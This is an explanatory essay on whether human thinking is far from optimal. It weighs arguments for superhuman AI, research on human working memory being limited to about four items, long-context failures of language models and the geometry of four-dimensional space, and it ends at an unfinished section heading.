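# Is human thinking far from optimal? Working memory, four-dimensional space and tasks where machines do better

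## The argument and the terms it uses

Human thinking has measurable limits. Most adults can keep only about four unfamiliar items in working memory, the information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Few people, if any, can picture four-dimensional space, which has four mutually perpendicular directions. Machines outperform the best people at a growing number of tasks, including long multiplication and chess. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat facts like these as evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, perhaps by a long way. Critics reply that the limits are sensible trade-offs in a brain with little energy available, or that people already have universality, the claimed ability to understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and memory.

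If the best human minds are already close to the limit of possible intelligence, AI systems should level off near them, however much computing power their builders buy. If the limit is much higher, progress has no particular reason to slow at the human level. Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asked how much more capable than people AI could become, and started from two definitions. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as any mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

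Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These definitions concern what a mind accomplishes, so a machine could meet them without thinking at all like a human.

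### The argument from limits

The argument has five steps:

1. People have some limit, L, on what they can do with their unaided brains.
2. L comes from the particular construction of the human brain. Neither the task nor physics imposes it.
3. A machine can lack L.
4. Lacking L improves performance on tasks that matter.
5. So performance above the human level is possible.

The conclusion covers only the tasks for which step 4 holds, and it follows only if the machine does not have a worse limit in place of L. Writers who rely on the argument tend to defend one or two steps and treat the rest as common sense.

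For step 1, the existence of a limit, Sotala gives a good example from the psychologist Gary Klein. When people mentally simulate how a situation will unfold, they tend to manage around three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit. Three factors can be enough to make useful predictions. One professor Klein described used inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market. But a modern airliner or operating system has far more interacting parts, and no single person understands the whole of one.

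The argument depends most on step 2, because a limit that came from the task would apply to a machine too. Luke Muehlhauser defended this step in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), a chapter of an online book about AI. He called the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", set by evolutionary constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, also argues in *The Problem* (2025) that the birth canal held back the evolution of larger brains, because a wider one would have hindered walking on two legs. MIRI adds that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence, which is close to the claim that humans are the least intelligent species able to start a civilization.

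The birth canal shows that one constraint on brain size is an accident of anatomy, but it is less clear that a bigger brain would have had a bigger working memory. Sotala reports an observation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that complicates the example. Natural selection can change brain size quickly, so if greater intelligence required only a bigger brain, evolution would probably have closed the gap between chimpanzees and humans much sooner. Other limits clearly come from the task. Weather forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in those observations grow with time. Some writers conclude from such cases that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this doesn't mean humans are close to them. That seems right, though it doesn't establish how far from those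 limits humans are.

On step 3, that a machine can lack the limit, the fullest statement is Muehlhauser's list of machine advantages:

- Speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can pass signals about four million times more quickly.
- Serial depth. The brain cannot rapidly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing a great many things in parallel. A machine can do both.
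- Computational resources. The skull and the body's energy supply restrict the brain, while a computer can be the size of a building or a city.
- Rationality. People form beliefs and pursue goals badly, and designers could build machines around approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning.
- Introspective access and editability. People can barely inspect their own mental procedures, let alone rewrite them.

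The entries on speed, serial depth and size are claims about hardware and have held up. The other two fit today's systems less well. Muehlhauser had in mind agents that engineers would design from the ground up to choose rationally, but today's leading systems are neural networks shaped by training, and MIRI stresses that engineers cannot say why such a network makes a given choice. Such a network has no obvious advantage over people in understanding itself, though its makers can still update it far more easily than anyone can update a brain.

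Sotala cautions that human working memory is different from a computer's memory chips. If a computer running a simulated human brain were given more chips, the simulated person would still hold the same few items in mind. Psychologists have suggested that people differ in working memory partly because they differ in how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which would make the limit a matter of organization. A machine avoids this limit only if somebody designs or trains it to work differently.

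Step 4, that escaping the limit would help, has had the least attention, and again Sotala argues for it most directly. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, and he expects an AI that could combine many causal factors in one explicit simulation to predict better than people. His evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. He concedes that those forecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than their rivals, and infers that even a small increase in the number of factors improves predictions considerably. The result could equally mean that the winners made better use of the same few factors, in which case raising the limit would help less than it seems.

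Bostrom approached the same step through animals, which fail to reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. The comparison is useful because it shows that some differences in performance come from the brain and can't be removed by experience. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue instead that small advantages can be decisive. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples through modest leads in technology and planning. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. The example is therefore poor evidence about what a better brain would add, although it is good evidence that a small lead can matter a great deal.

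The oldest of these works, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good, starts where the five steps end. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued from performance above the human level to performance far above it, and relied little on human weakness. He thought machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but people were more imaginative.

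### The argument by induction

A separate argument is that machines have outperformed the best humans at one task after another, so the best human performance is not the best possible. This argument does not require identifying what limits human thinking. MIRI argues from history that once people find a way to automate a computational task, computers generally end up doing it far better and faster than people can. Muehlhauser made the same argument in 2011 using arithmetic as his example, and expected similarly wide gaps in chess and driving within another twenty years.

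The argument hardly needs induction for a task that machines have already won, because a single program that beats every human player performs above the human maximum. It does need induction for the tasks where people still lead, and the sample it draws on may be unrepresentative. Arithmetic, chess, Go and the prediction of protein structures all have answers or results that engineers can check a program against, and it would not be surprising if machines overtook people at such tasks first. The winners were also mostly narrow systems that each do one kind of task, and a collection of these falls short of a single mind that excels at all of them.

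MIRI's point about how quickly machines overtook humans is better than its tally of machine victories. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing, without seeing any human games, and was stronger than any person after three days. If top human players had been close to the best possible play, the programs should have improved more slowly as they reached the human level. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Muehlhauser quotes, expected machines to pass humans just as quickly in general intelligence. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans, he thought the best answer was probably "Yes, but only briefly." The speed of progress in Go shows that there was room above the human level, but not how much, or whether other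 tasks have as much.

### Three meanings of "far from optimal"

In *The Problem*, MIRI describes humans as "very far from optimal on core scientific abilities, such as mental math". Optimal means the best possible performance on a given task with a given budget of time, memory and energy, so the phrase can mean quite different things depending on the task and budget.

"Far from optimal" can mean short of perfect performance on a task. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance is the headroom, which varies widely between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, because an attentive adult plays it perfectly and even a superintelligence could do no better against another perfect player. Guessing the toss of a fair coin also has none, because no information helps predict the result. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers in one's head has a lot of headroom.

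"Far from optimal" can also mean short of what any physical system could do. Yudkowsky and Soares use this standard when they estimate how fast a mind could run. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If a machine needs a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a billion operations per second gives the equivalent of a million spikes per second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This figure is for speed along a single chain of signals. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take to reproduce a neuron's "decision" to fire. The estimate also leaves out the cost of electricity.

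The brain looks much better once energy use is taken into account. MIRI grants that transistors are currently far less energy-efficient than neurons. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reliable signalling along the brain's wiring would need about one watt at minimum, and estimates of what the brain actually uses for this are within roughly a factor of ten of that figure. (The minimum assumes the brain's existing wiring layout, and a better layout might need less.) So the same organ can be thousands of times slower than physics permits and fairly close to a physical limit on energy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility that the laws of physics will stop the human brain from evolving into a much more powerful thinking machine. That limit would apply to brains that use neurons, but not necessarily to computers.

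The remaining meaning of "far from optimal" is "short of the best use of one's own brain." Computer scientists call a system boundedly optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same limited hardware. A person can be far from optimal by the standard of the task but close to boundedly optimal. For example, a shopper with twenty items who wants to know whether she has enough cash can round each price to the nearest dollar and keep a running total in her head. If the cents are evenly spread, each rounding is off by about 29 cents on average (in the root-mean-square sense), and since the errors partly cancel, the total is off by about 0.29 × √20, or $1.30. To get the exact sum, as the till does, she would have to carry four digits through twenty additions while shopping, and she would probably make larger mistakes, so rounding may be about the best method for the brain she has.

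Experts may work in a similar way. In the 2016 preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala described an expert's mental representations as in a sense an optimal solution, because the expert has learned the smallest set of cues that identifies the right action and can therefore choose well "using the least amount of thought". This does not count against the argument from limits. The shopper has little to gain from a better method, and to do much better she would need a calculator or a different brain, which is the kind of change step 3 concerns. A defender of human reasoning and a believer in superintelligence can therefore both be right about the same error.

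### Four conclusions that people run together

The claim that machines can be more intelligent than people can mean several things. One is that machines can exceed humans at all, as calculators have long done in arithmetic. Another is that they can do so by a wide margin, which depends on how far above the human level performance can go in each task. Muehlhauser tries to convey the scale by remarking that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. This makes the human range look narrow, but the comparison includes nothing above the human level, so showing how far the scale continues upward takes other evidence.

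A further claim is that one system can exceed humans across the board, as Bostrom's definition requires, and another is that this will happen soon. The philosopher David Chalmers made the stages explicit in 2010. As quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, his premises are that there will be AI before long, soon after that AI+, which is above the human level, and soon after that AI++, which is far above it, unless something intervenes. Each premise combines a claim about what will follow with a claim about how quickly, so a reader can accept the order of events while doubting the pace.

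Measured limits of human thought mainly help show whether and where machines might do better than people, and sometimes roughly by how much. They don't help predict when, since human working memory was as small when Good wrote as it is now. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computer hardware would match it.

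Breadth is also harder to infer from human limits, because a list of separate weaknesses does not show that one system could be free of them all. A variant of Good's argument might fill that gap. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could, if the design work went well enough, build successors with the abilities it lacked. The argument would then depend on whether step 4 holds for the single task of designing minds, that is, whether more speed and memory would keep improving the results or slow experiments would limit progress.

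## Working memory: about four things at a time

Working memory probably holds about four things at a time, fewer than the seven most people have heard of. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller wrote a famous paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", and most adults can repeat about seven random digits read out at one per second. But they usually help themselves by saying the digits silently or by grouping them like a telephone number. When experimenters prevent this, the figure drops to about four.

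Miller's more lasting result was that the limit applies to the number of units, which he called chunks, much more than to the information in each unit. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so seven digits carry about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. If people could hold a fixed 23 bits, they would manage 23 binary digits but only two or three such words. In the experiments Miller reported, they managed about nine binary digits and five words.

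Familiarity determines what counts as a chunk. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who sees no pattern in them, but four to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS.

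### From seven to four

The best-known evidence for the smaller number comes from a test with coloured squares. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people a few squares very briefly, blanked the screen for about a second, and then showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People rarely missed a change among three squares or fewer, and did steadily worse as the number rose. Luck and Vogel concluded that visual working memory holds about four colours. It also seemed to hold four whole objects as easily as four colours, so that people could retain sixteen features if these belonged to only four things. (Later experimenters found that extra features do carry some cost.)

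Cowan supplied the formula that converts scores on this test into a capacity. Suppose a person holds *k* of the *N* squares in mind, and the experimenter asks whether one particular square has changed. With probability *k*/*N* the person remembers that square and answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses and is right half the time. If H is the share of changes that the person detects, and CR is the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged, then both equal *k*/*N* + ½(1 − *k*/*N*), and a little rearranging gives

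*k* = *N* × (H + CR − 1).

With eight squares, someone who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of trial therefore has a capacity of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or four. Someone who only guesses has H + CR = 1 and a capacity of zero.

Cowan gathered further evidence from many tasks that stop people from forming new chunks, for instance by showing too much at once or by making people repeat a word aloud while the items appear. Estimates of the population average clustered around four and ranged from three to five. In a later experiment, Chen and Cowan taught people arbitrary pairs of words, such as "desk" and "ball", until each pair had become a unit. When people couldn't rehearse silently, they recalled about three units from a list, whether the units were single words or learned pairs. Saults and Cowan showed people coloured squares while loudspeakers played spoken digits. People who tried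 to remember both kept about four items in all, as long as a burst of meaningless sights and sounds wiped out any lingering sensory trace. These results are hard to explain if the limit applies only to vision or only to speech.

Not everyone accepts the figure of four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) lists average estimates for adults from about three to nearly seven, and some of the higher ones come from the coloured-squares test. In the paper's own experiments, people scored higher on that test when they saw the squares for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second, presumably because the extra time let them regroup the squares. Another test, in which people press a different key for each feature of a figure, gave an estimate about one unit higher than the brief squares test. Morra and colleagues think that both tests draw on the same capacity,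 but that the squares test uses one unit of it for the comparison. On this reading, the estimate of five counts the comparison procedure as well as the items, while the estimate of four counts only the items.

A deeper dispute is about why working memory is limited. According to the slot theory, it has a fixed number of places, each for one item, and an item without a place leaves no trace. According to the shared-resource theory, people spread a limited supply of attention over everything they are trying to remember, so each additional item makes their memory of the others less exact. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a slot model that predicted the results of a whole set of trials with the squares, using one value for capacity and assuming that people guess about items without a slot. But in those trials people only had to say whether a colour had changed. When they have to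 pick out the remembered colour on a colour wheel, their answers become less exact even as the number of squares goes from one to two, which a simple slot theory doesn't predict. With many squares, some answers look like guesses, which an evenly shared resource doesn't predict. Models that combine the two theories now do better than either alone on visual tasks.

For lists of words, the best current explanation is that items interfere with one another. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word from the list. They chose a wrong word more often when the list was longer, but it nearly always came from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen, but had lost track of which word went where. People seem to run short of temporary links between items and their places.

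The argument from limits doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because under every theory performance worsens quickly after the first few items. The theories differ on whether "four" is a real boundary or a convenient summary of a gradual decline, and on where the limit comes from. The source of the limit matters when comparing people with machines.

### Relating several variables at once

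The argument holds only if the limit restricts reasoning as well as the recall of things like coloured squares. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) reports the closest test of this. Such a test is hard to design because people break a complicated problem into parts and deal with them one at a time. The experimenters therefore chose problems that are hard to split up in this way, namely statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

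The problems used invented data on everyday topics. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is an interaction between two variables. If the difference between carrot and chocolate is greater for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction involves three variables, and a fourth can alter that difference in turn. Each participant saw a set of bar graphs with an incomplete description and had to complete the description to match the graphs. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience of reading this kind of data, so chance variation or unfamiliarity with graphs is unlikely to explain the results.

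Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables participants did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables together. To try to rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that bigger problems just contain more to read, they compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about the same number of bars and words. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news account of the study, participants said things like "I kept losing information" after the harder problems.

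The participants could still look at the bars for any information they lost. With two values for each variable, a five-way interaction takes 2⁵, or 32, bars. To work out the interaction, one can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and so on down to one. That makes 31 subtractions, which a patient person with a pencil could finish in a few minutes. But the participants could not grasp the whole relation at once and see whether a sentence described it.

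The study tested only thirty people on one kind of task. Some of their trouble may have come from language, because a sentence about a difference between differences between differences is hard to follow whatever it describes. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford concluded from the study that if the world had five dimensions, we would not be able to understand it. That doesn't follow, because people often come to understand piece by piece a structure that they could never take in all at once.

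Even so, this is better evidence than most that escaping the limit would help, which is the neglected step in the argument from limits. It also fits Gary Klein's observation that people simulate situations with about three causal factors. How much the limit matters outside the laboratory depends on how many real problems are hard to break into parts. Halford feared that an overloaded worker coordinating firefighting might fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. That is plausible for decisions under time pressure. A scientist with a year to think has time to work in steps, but she still has to notice that five things belong together before she can start subtracting.

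### Multiplying 47 by 68

Some tasks fill working memory even though they are easy to split into smaller steps. To multiply 47 by 68 in their heads, most people would split the problem into 47 × 60 and 47 × 8, then split each of those again. The table lists the numbers they still need after each step.

| Step just finished | Numbers still needed | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 47, 68, 2,400 | 3 |
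| 7 × 60 = 420 | 47, 8, 2,400, 420 | 4 |
| 2,400 + 420 = 2,820 | 47, 8, 2,820 | 3 |
| 40 × 8 = 320 | 7, 8, 2,820, 320 | 4 |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 2,820, 320, 56 | 3 |
| 320 + 56 = 376 | 2,820, 376 | 2 |
| 2,820 + 376 = 3,196 | 3,196 | 1 |

The count reaches four twice, and even that understates the load. It treats 2,820 as one chunk, though for most people it is two or three, and it leaves out remembering which step comes next. On paper, the same person never has to hold more than three digits at once, two to multiply and one carried from the previous column. The numbers 2,820 and 376 stay on the page until it is time to add them.

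Choi (2026) points out in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a person who multiplies reliably with a pencil but fails without one is following the same rules both times. The person knows how to multiply but can't keep the intermediate results in memory, so the limit comes from human storage rather than from the task.

Practice raises the limit, though not very far. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a 20-year-old stage performer, AB, who had practised mental arithmetic for several hours a day since childhood. AB squared numbers with the identity A² = (A + d)(A − d) + d², choosing d so that one of the factors became a round number. For 3,456² he would compute 3,000 × 3,912 = 11,736,000 and then add 456², which he worked out the same way as 500 × 412 + 44². This method replaces one hard multiplication with several easy ones, but he had to remember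 the partial results. He converted some of these into words (736 became "key mug", with a consonant for each digit) and kept track of another digit on his fingers. A pocket calculator squares numbers instantly and without error, whereas AB took about 30 seconds to square a four-digit number and got about 45% of five-digit squares wrong.

### What practice does to the limit

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that a student known as SF used chunking to raise his digit span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice. He later reached 82. An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and SF tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed.

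For four days SF did little better than anyone else, and he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he passed ten digits. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group could not be a time, he turned it into an age, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by reading him lists that did not fit any running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When they gave him lists made up entirely of possible times, it rose by more than 25%.

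SF also needed a way to keep the running times in order, because twenty or so are still far too many to hold in mind. He arranged the groups of digits into larger groups, and eventually arranged those into even larger ones. A woman in the same research programme coded digits as dates and times of day, which at first worked about as well as SF's running times. But she tried to hold all the codes in mind together instead of grouping them further, and she got stuck at about 18 digits, or four coded groups.

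SF's performance also showed a limit of about four. His groups contained three or four digits, and he never combined more than three or four groups into a larger one. His span for consonants did not improve, because he could not treat letters as running times and had no comparable knowledge to connect them with. Live Science describes a trained memoriser who could repeat 80 digits but only about seven words, like everyone else. Chase and Ericsson concluded that short-term memory reliably holds only three or four units, however much a person practises. SF had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory and retrieve them.

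They also argued that if an expert can fetch material from long-term memory within a few seconds, that material should count as part of working memory. Working memory would then grow with skill, and the human limit would look less severe. Whether to use the term this way is partly a matter of taste, but experts' quick access to long-term memory is a serious objection to picturing human thought as four small items in a row. A physicist who thinks about "entropy" is using one chunk that took years to build, and four such chunks can hold a great deal.

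Chunking can't help with a combination that nobody has learned yet. SF practised for hundreds of hours to gain an advantage with one kind of material. Someone who meets five unfamiliar variables has no chunk that contains them, and has to build one from parts small enough to fit in working memory. The limit therefore affects new ideas more than practised ones, which is a disadvantage in research.

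### Is a small working memory a defect?

People with larger working memories tend to reason better. A meta-analysis by Phillip Ackerman and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Symmetry*, estimated the correlation between working memory and reasoning at .47, after correcting for measurement error. The two therefore share about 22% of their variance (.47 squared). Even in the studies with the strongest results, they share no more than half.

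Attempts to show that more working memory causes better reasoning have had little success. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports that training improved people's performance on working-memory tasks but not on analogies. The pilot study *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* gave people puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, with and without a sketchpad for partial solutions. The researchers expected memory to matter less when people could use the sketchpad, but the results went against this prediction. Perhaps some other ability, such as control of attention, improves scores on both memory and reasoning tests.

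These correlations come from differences between people, most of whom hold between three and five chunks, so they can't show what would happen to a mind that held forty. Halford's experiment is more informative here because it varied the demands of the problem instead of comparing people.

A bolder reply is that the small memory is an advantage. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults do partly because they take in less at a time. An adult who stores a whole phrase has to work out which part means what, while a child who catches only fragments is already close to the pieces the language is built from. Three years later Jeffrey Elman reported support from a simulation. He trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, some with clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when it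 trained on the full language with its full memory, but succeeded when Elman wiped its memory every few words at first and lengthened the interval as training went on.

The result did not hold up well. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found that these learned the full language from the start, with no need for a restricted memory or simplified sentences. The more they made the artificial language resemble a real one, by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs, the more a simple start became a disadvantage. They suspected that Elman's network had failed because of the settings with which its training began. Today's language models are further evidence against the idea that learning grammar requires a small memory. Engineers often begin with shorter texts to save computation, but even those run to thousands of words, and the models learn grammar very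 well. (They also see vastly more text than any child hears, so a small memory might still help a learner with little data.)

Another problem with using Newport's idea to defend the adult limit is that the idea concerns children's learning. In a version of the coloured-squares test, seven-year-olds held about 1.5 items and adults about three. If a small memory is better because it helps children learn, that explains why children should have one, but not why adults should stop at four. Whether the limit has other benefits, or is a sensible use of the brain's limited resources, is part of the wider question of why human thought has the limits it does.

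A chimpanzee called Ayumu has also played a large part in this debate. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a test in which numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. With five numerals, Ayumu was right on about 80% of trials, even when the numerals were visible for only a fifth of a second. University students did about as well when they had longer to look, but their accuracy fell to about 40% at the shortest exposure. Matsuzawa suggested that human ancestors had given up this kind of memory in exchange for language.

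The robotics researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer builds on this in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021). He calls the ape's task "completely impossible" for people, and wonders whether a memory bottleneck pushed humans to invent language and other tools for thinking. But Ayumu had trained for a long time, and the students had hardly trained at all. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave people practice in 2009, their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result the following year. Without a real difference between the species, there is no sign that humans traded anything away. The bottleneck might still have encouraged the invention of language, but that idea has lost its best evidence.

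Nobody has yet shown a clear benefit from holding four items instead of more. There is good evidence that holding more helps with one kind of problem, but only weak evidence that it helps in general. It is fair to call the limit a defect when the task is to relate five variables or multiply long numbers. The word is too strong if it means that evolution could have given people a bigger working memory without any trade-off.

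### Whether machines escape the limit

An ordinary computer program can easily do all the tasks above. It can store and repeat a million digits, and it can compute a five-way interaction before a person has finished reading the labels. But it does only what someone has written it to do. Language models are more interesting to compare with people because they handle unfamiliar problems in ordinary language, without being told in advance which facts will matter.

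A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Engineers count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered models with windows of about a million tokens, enough for several long novels. The size of the window and the four-chunk limit on human working memory are measures of different things. Choi classes the context window with the paper that people write on, as external storage for a computation, and that seems more accurate than comparing it to working memory. A person with an encyclopedia open on the desk has a lot of text available but still thinks about only a few things at once.

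However, the window has a large advantage over paper because a model can draw on every earlier token each time it produces a new one, whereas a reader has to look back through the pages. The model does this through a mechanism called attention, which weights each earlier token by how relevant it appears and combines the information from all of them. The better test of a model's working memory is therefore how well it uses the window's contents.

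On that test, the models of 2025 did much worse than their window sizes suggested. Ali Modarressi and colleagues built a benchmark called NoLiMa, which hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Finding the sentence takes only one step of inference, but the models got much worse at it when only the length of the text increased. They all had windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, most scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, and GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

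Another study from 2025 more closely resembles the experiments on people. Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun gave language models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the values of the same few labels, then asked for the latest value of each. A person with pencil and paper would cross out the old value each time. The models' accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the outdated values piled up, even though the right answers came just before the question. Most of the mistakes were old values of the correct label. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped little. Larger models were less affected by the interference, but a longer context window made no clear difference.

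Psychologists call this proactive interference, and it is a classic cause of forgetting in people. The errors also recall Oberauer's word lists, where people knew the words and mixed up their places. The resemblance may come from the way attention works. The weights that it assigns have to add up to one, so similar items compete for them. Suppose that the right item gets a relevance score 4 points higher than each of *n* similar but wrong ones. In the standard formula, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the item's score, the right item's share is

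1 / (1 + *n* × e⁻⁴).

With 10 competitors that is about 85%, with 100 it is 35%, and with 1,000 it is 5%. A real model combines many such calculations and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so these figures don't predict any model's accuracy. They illustrate how a system can hold every item and still fail to pick out the one it needs.

This complicates the claim that the human limit is an accident of the brain. If two systems as different as a brain and a language model both confuse similar items, part of the limit may come from a method they share, which is searching memory for things that resemble what is needed. This method lets a person or a model find a relevant fact without knowing where it is stored, but the task does not require it. A database that files each value under its label and overwrites the old one will return the latest value even after a billion updates. A language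 model that can write and run programs can use such a database whenever it identifies the need.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the newest systems do. A large context window is still poor evidence that a system does well, for the reason these tests exposed. A fair comparison with Halford's academics would give a current model the five-way graphs and forbid it to write anything down before answering, because a model that can write needs only to do 31 subtractions.

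## Four-dimensional space: what people can and cannot learn

Most people can rotate a cube in their heads, but hardly anyone reports being able to do the same with its four-dimensional counterpart. In experiments, some people become surprisingly good at particular four-dimensional tasks with practice, though it is hard to tell how they do it. It is therefore unclear whether people completely lack the ability to picture a fourth dimension, which would seem a more basic limit on human thought than a working memory of only four items.

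The fourth dimension here is a direction in space. Physicists also treat time as a fourth dimension, but that is a separate subject.

### The geometry

Two numbers are enough to locate a point on a sheet of paper. Locating a point in a room takes three, such as its distances from the floor and two neighbouring walls. Four-dimensional space adds another direction at right angles to the first three, so locating a point takes four numbers. A room has no such direction, but the mathematics works just as well with it.

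Pythagoras's theorem still gives distances in four dimensions. Two points in a room that differ by *a*, *b* and *c* along its length, width and height are √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) apart. A step of length *d* in the fourth direction is perpendicular to the line between them, so applying the theorem again gives a total distance of √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²).

The four-dimensional version of a cube is a hypercube. If its sides have length 1, its corners can be given four coordinates that are each 0 or 1, so it has 2⁴, or 16, corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2, or 32, edges. A square is bounded by lines, a cube by squares and a hypercube by cubes. Each of these cubes consists of the points in the hypercube where one coordinate is fixed at 0 or 1 and the other three vary. There are four coordinates to fix and two values for each, so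 there are eight cubes.

Rotation is harder to understand in four dimensions. A basic rotation turns one direction towards another and leaves everything perpendicular to both fixed. Three dimensions have three pairs of perpendicular directions, so a solid object can turn in three basic planes, and each turn leaves a line fixed, its axis. With four dimensions there are six pairs, and each turn leaves a whole plane fixed, unlike any motion in ordinary experience.

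### Spheres in a box

Analogies with two and three dimensions are a good guide to higher dimensions only up to a point, as a standard puzzle shows. Four circles of radius 1, placed in the corners of a square box with sides of length 4, touch their neighbours and leave a gap in the middle where a small circle fits. In three dimensions, eight balls of radius 1 fill the corners of a cubic box, and the ball that fits between them is slightly larger than that small circle. These two cases wrongly suggest that in higher dimensions, too, the middle sphere will always be smaller than the spheres around it and enclosed by them.

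The centre of each corner sphere is 1 unit from the middle of the box along each axis. In *n* dimensions, its distance from the middle is therefore the square root of *n* ones added together, or √*n*. The corner sphere's radius takes up 1 unit of that distance, so the middle sphere has a radius of √*n* − 1.

| Dimensions | Spheres in the corners | Radius of the middle sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
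| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 9 |

In four dimensions the middle sphere is the same size as the others. In nine it touches the walls of the box, and in ten it pokes out through them, although the corner spheres still hold it in place. This happens because the corners of the box get further from the centre with each added dimension, while the walls are always 2 units away.

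Few people can picture any of this beyond three dimensions, but anyone who accepts Pythagoras's theorem can check the argument in a minute. Mathematicians also rely on calculation to study how spheres pack together in higher dimensions, or how many can touch a central one. People have therefore learned a great deal about four dimensions without being able to picture them.

### Pointing home in a four-dimensional maze

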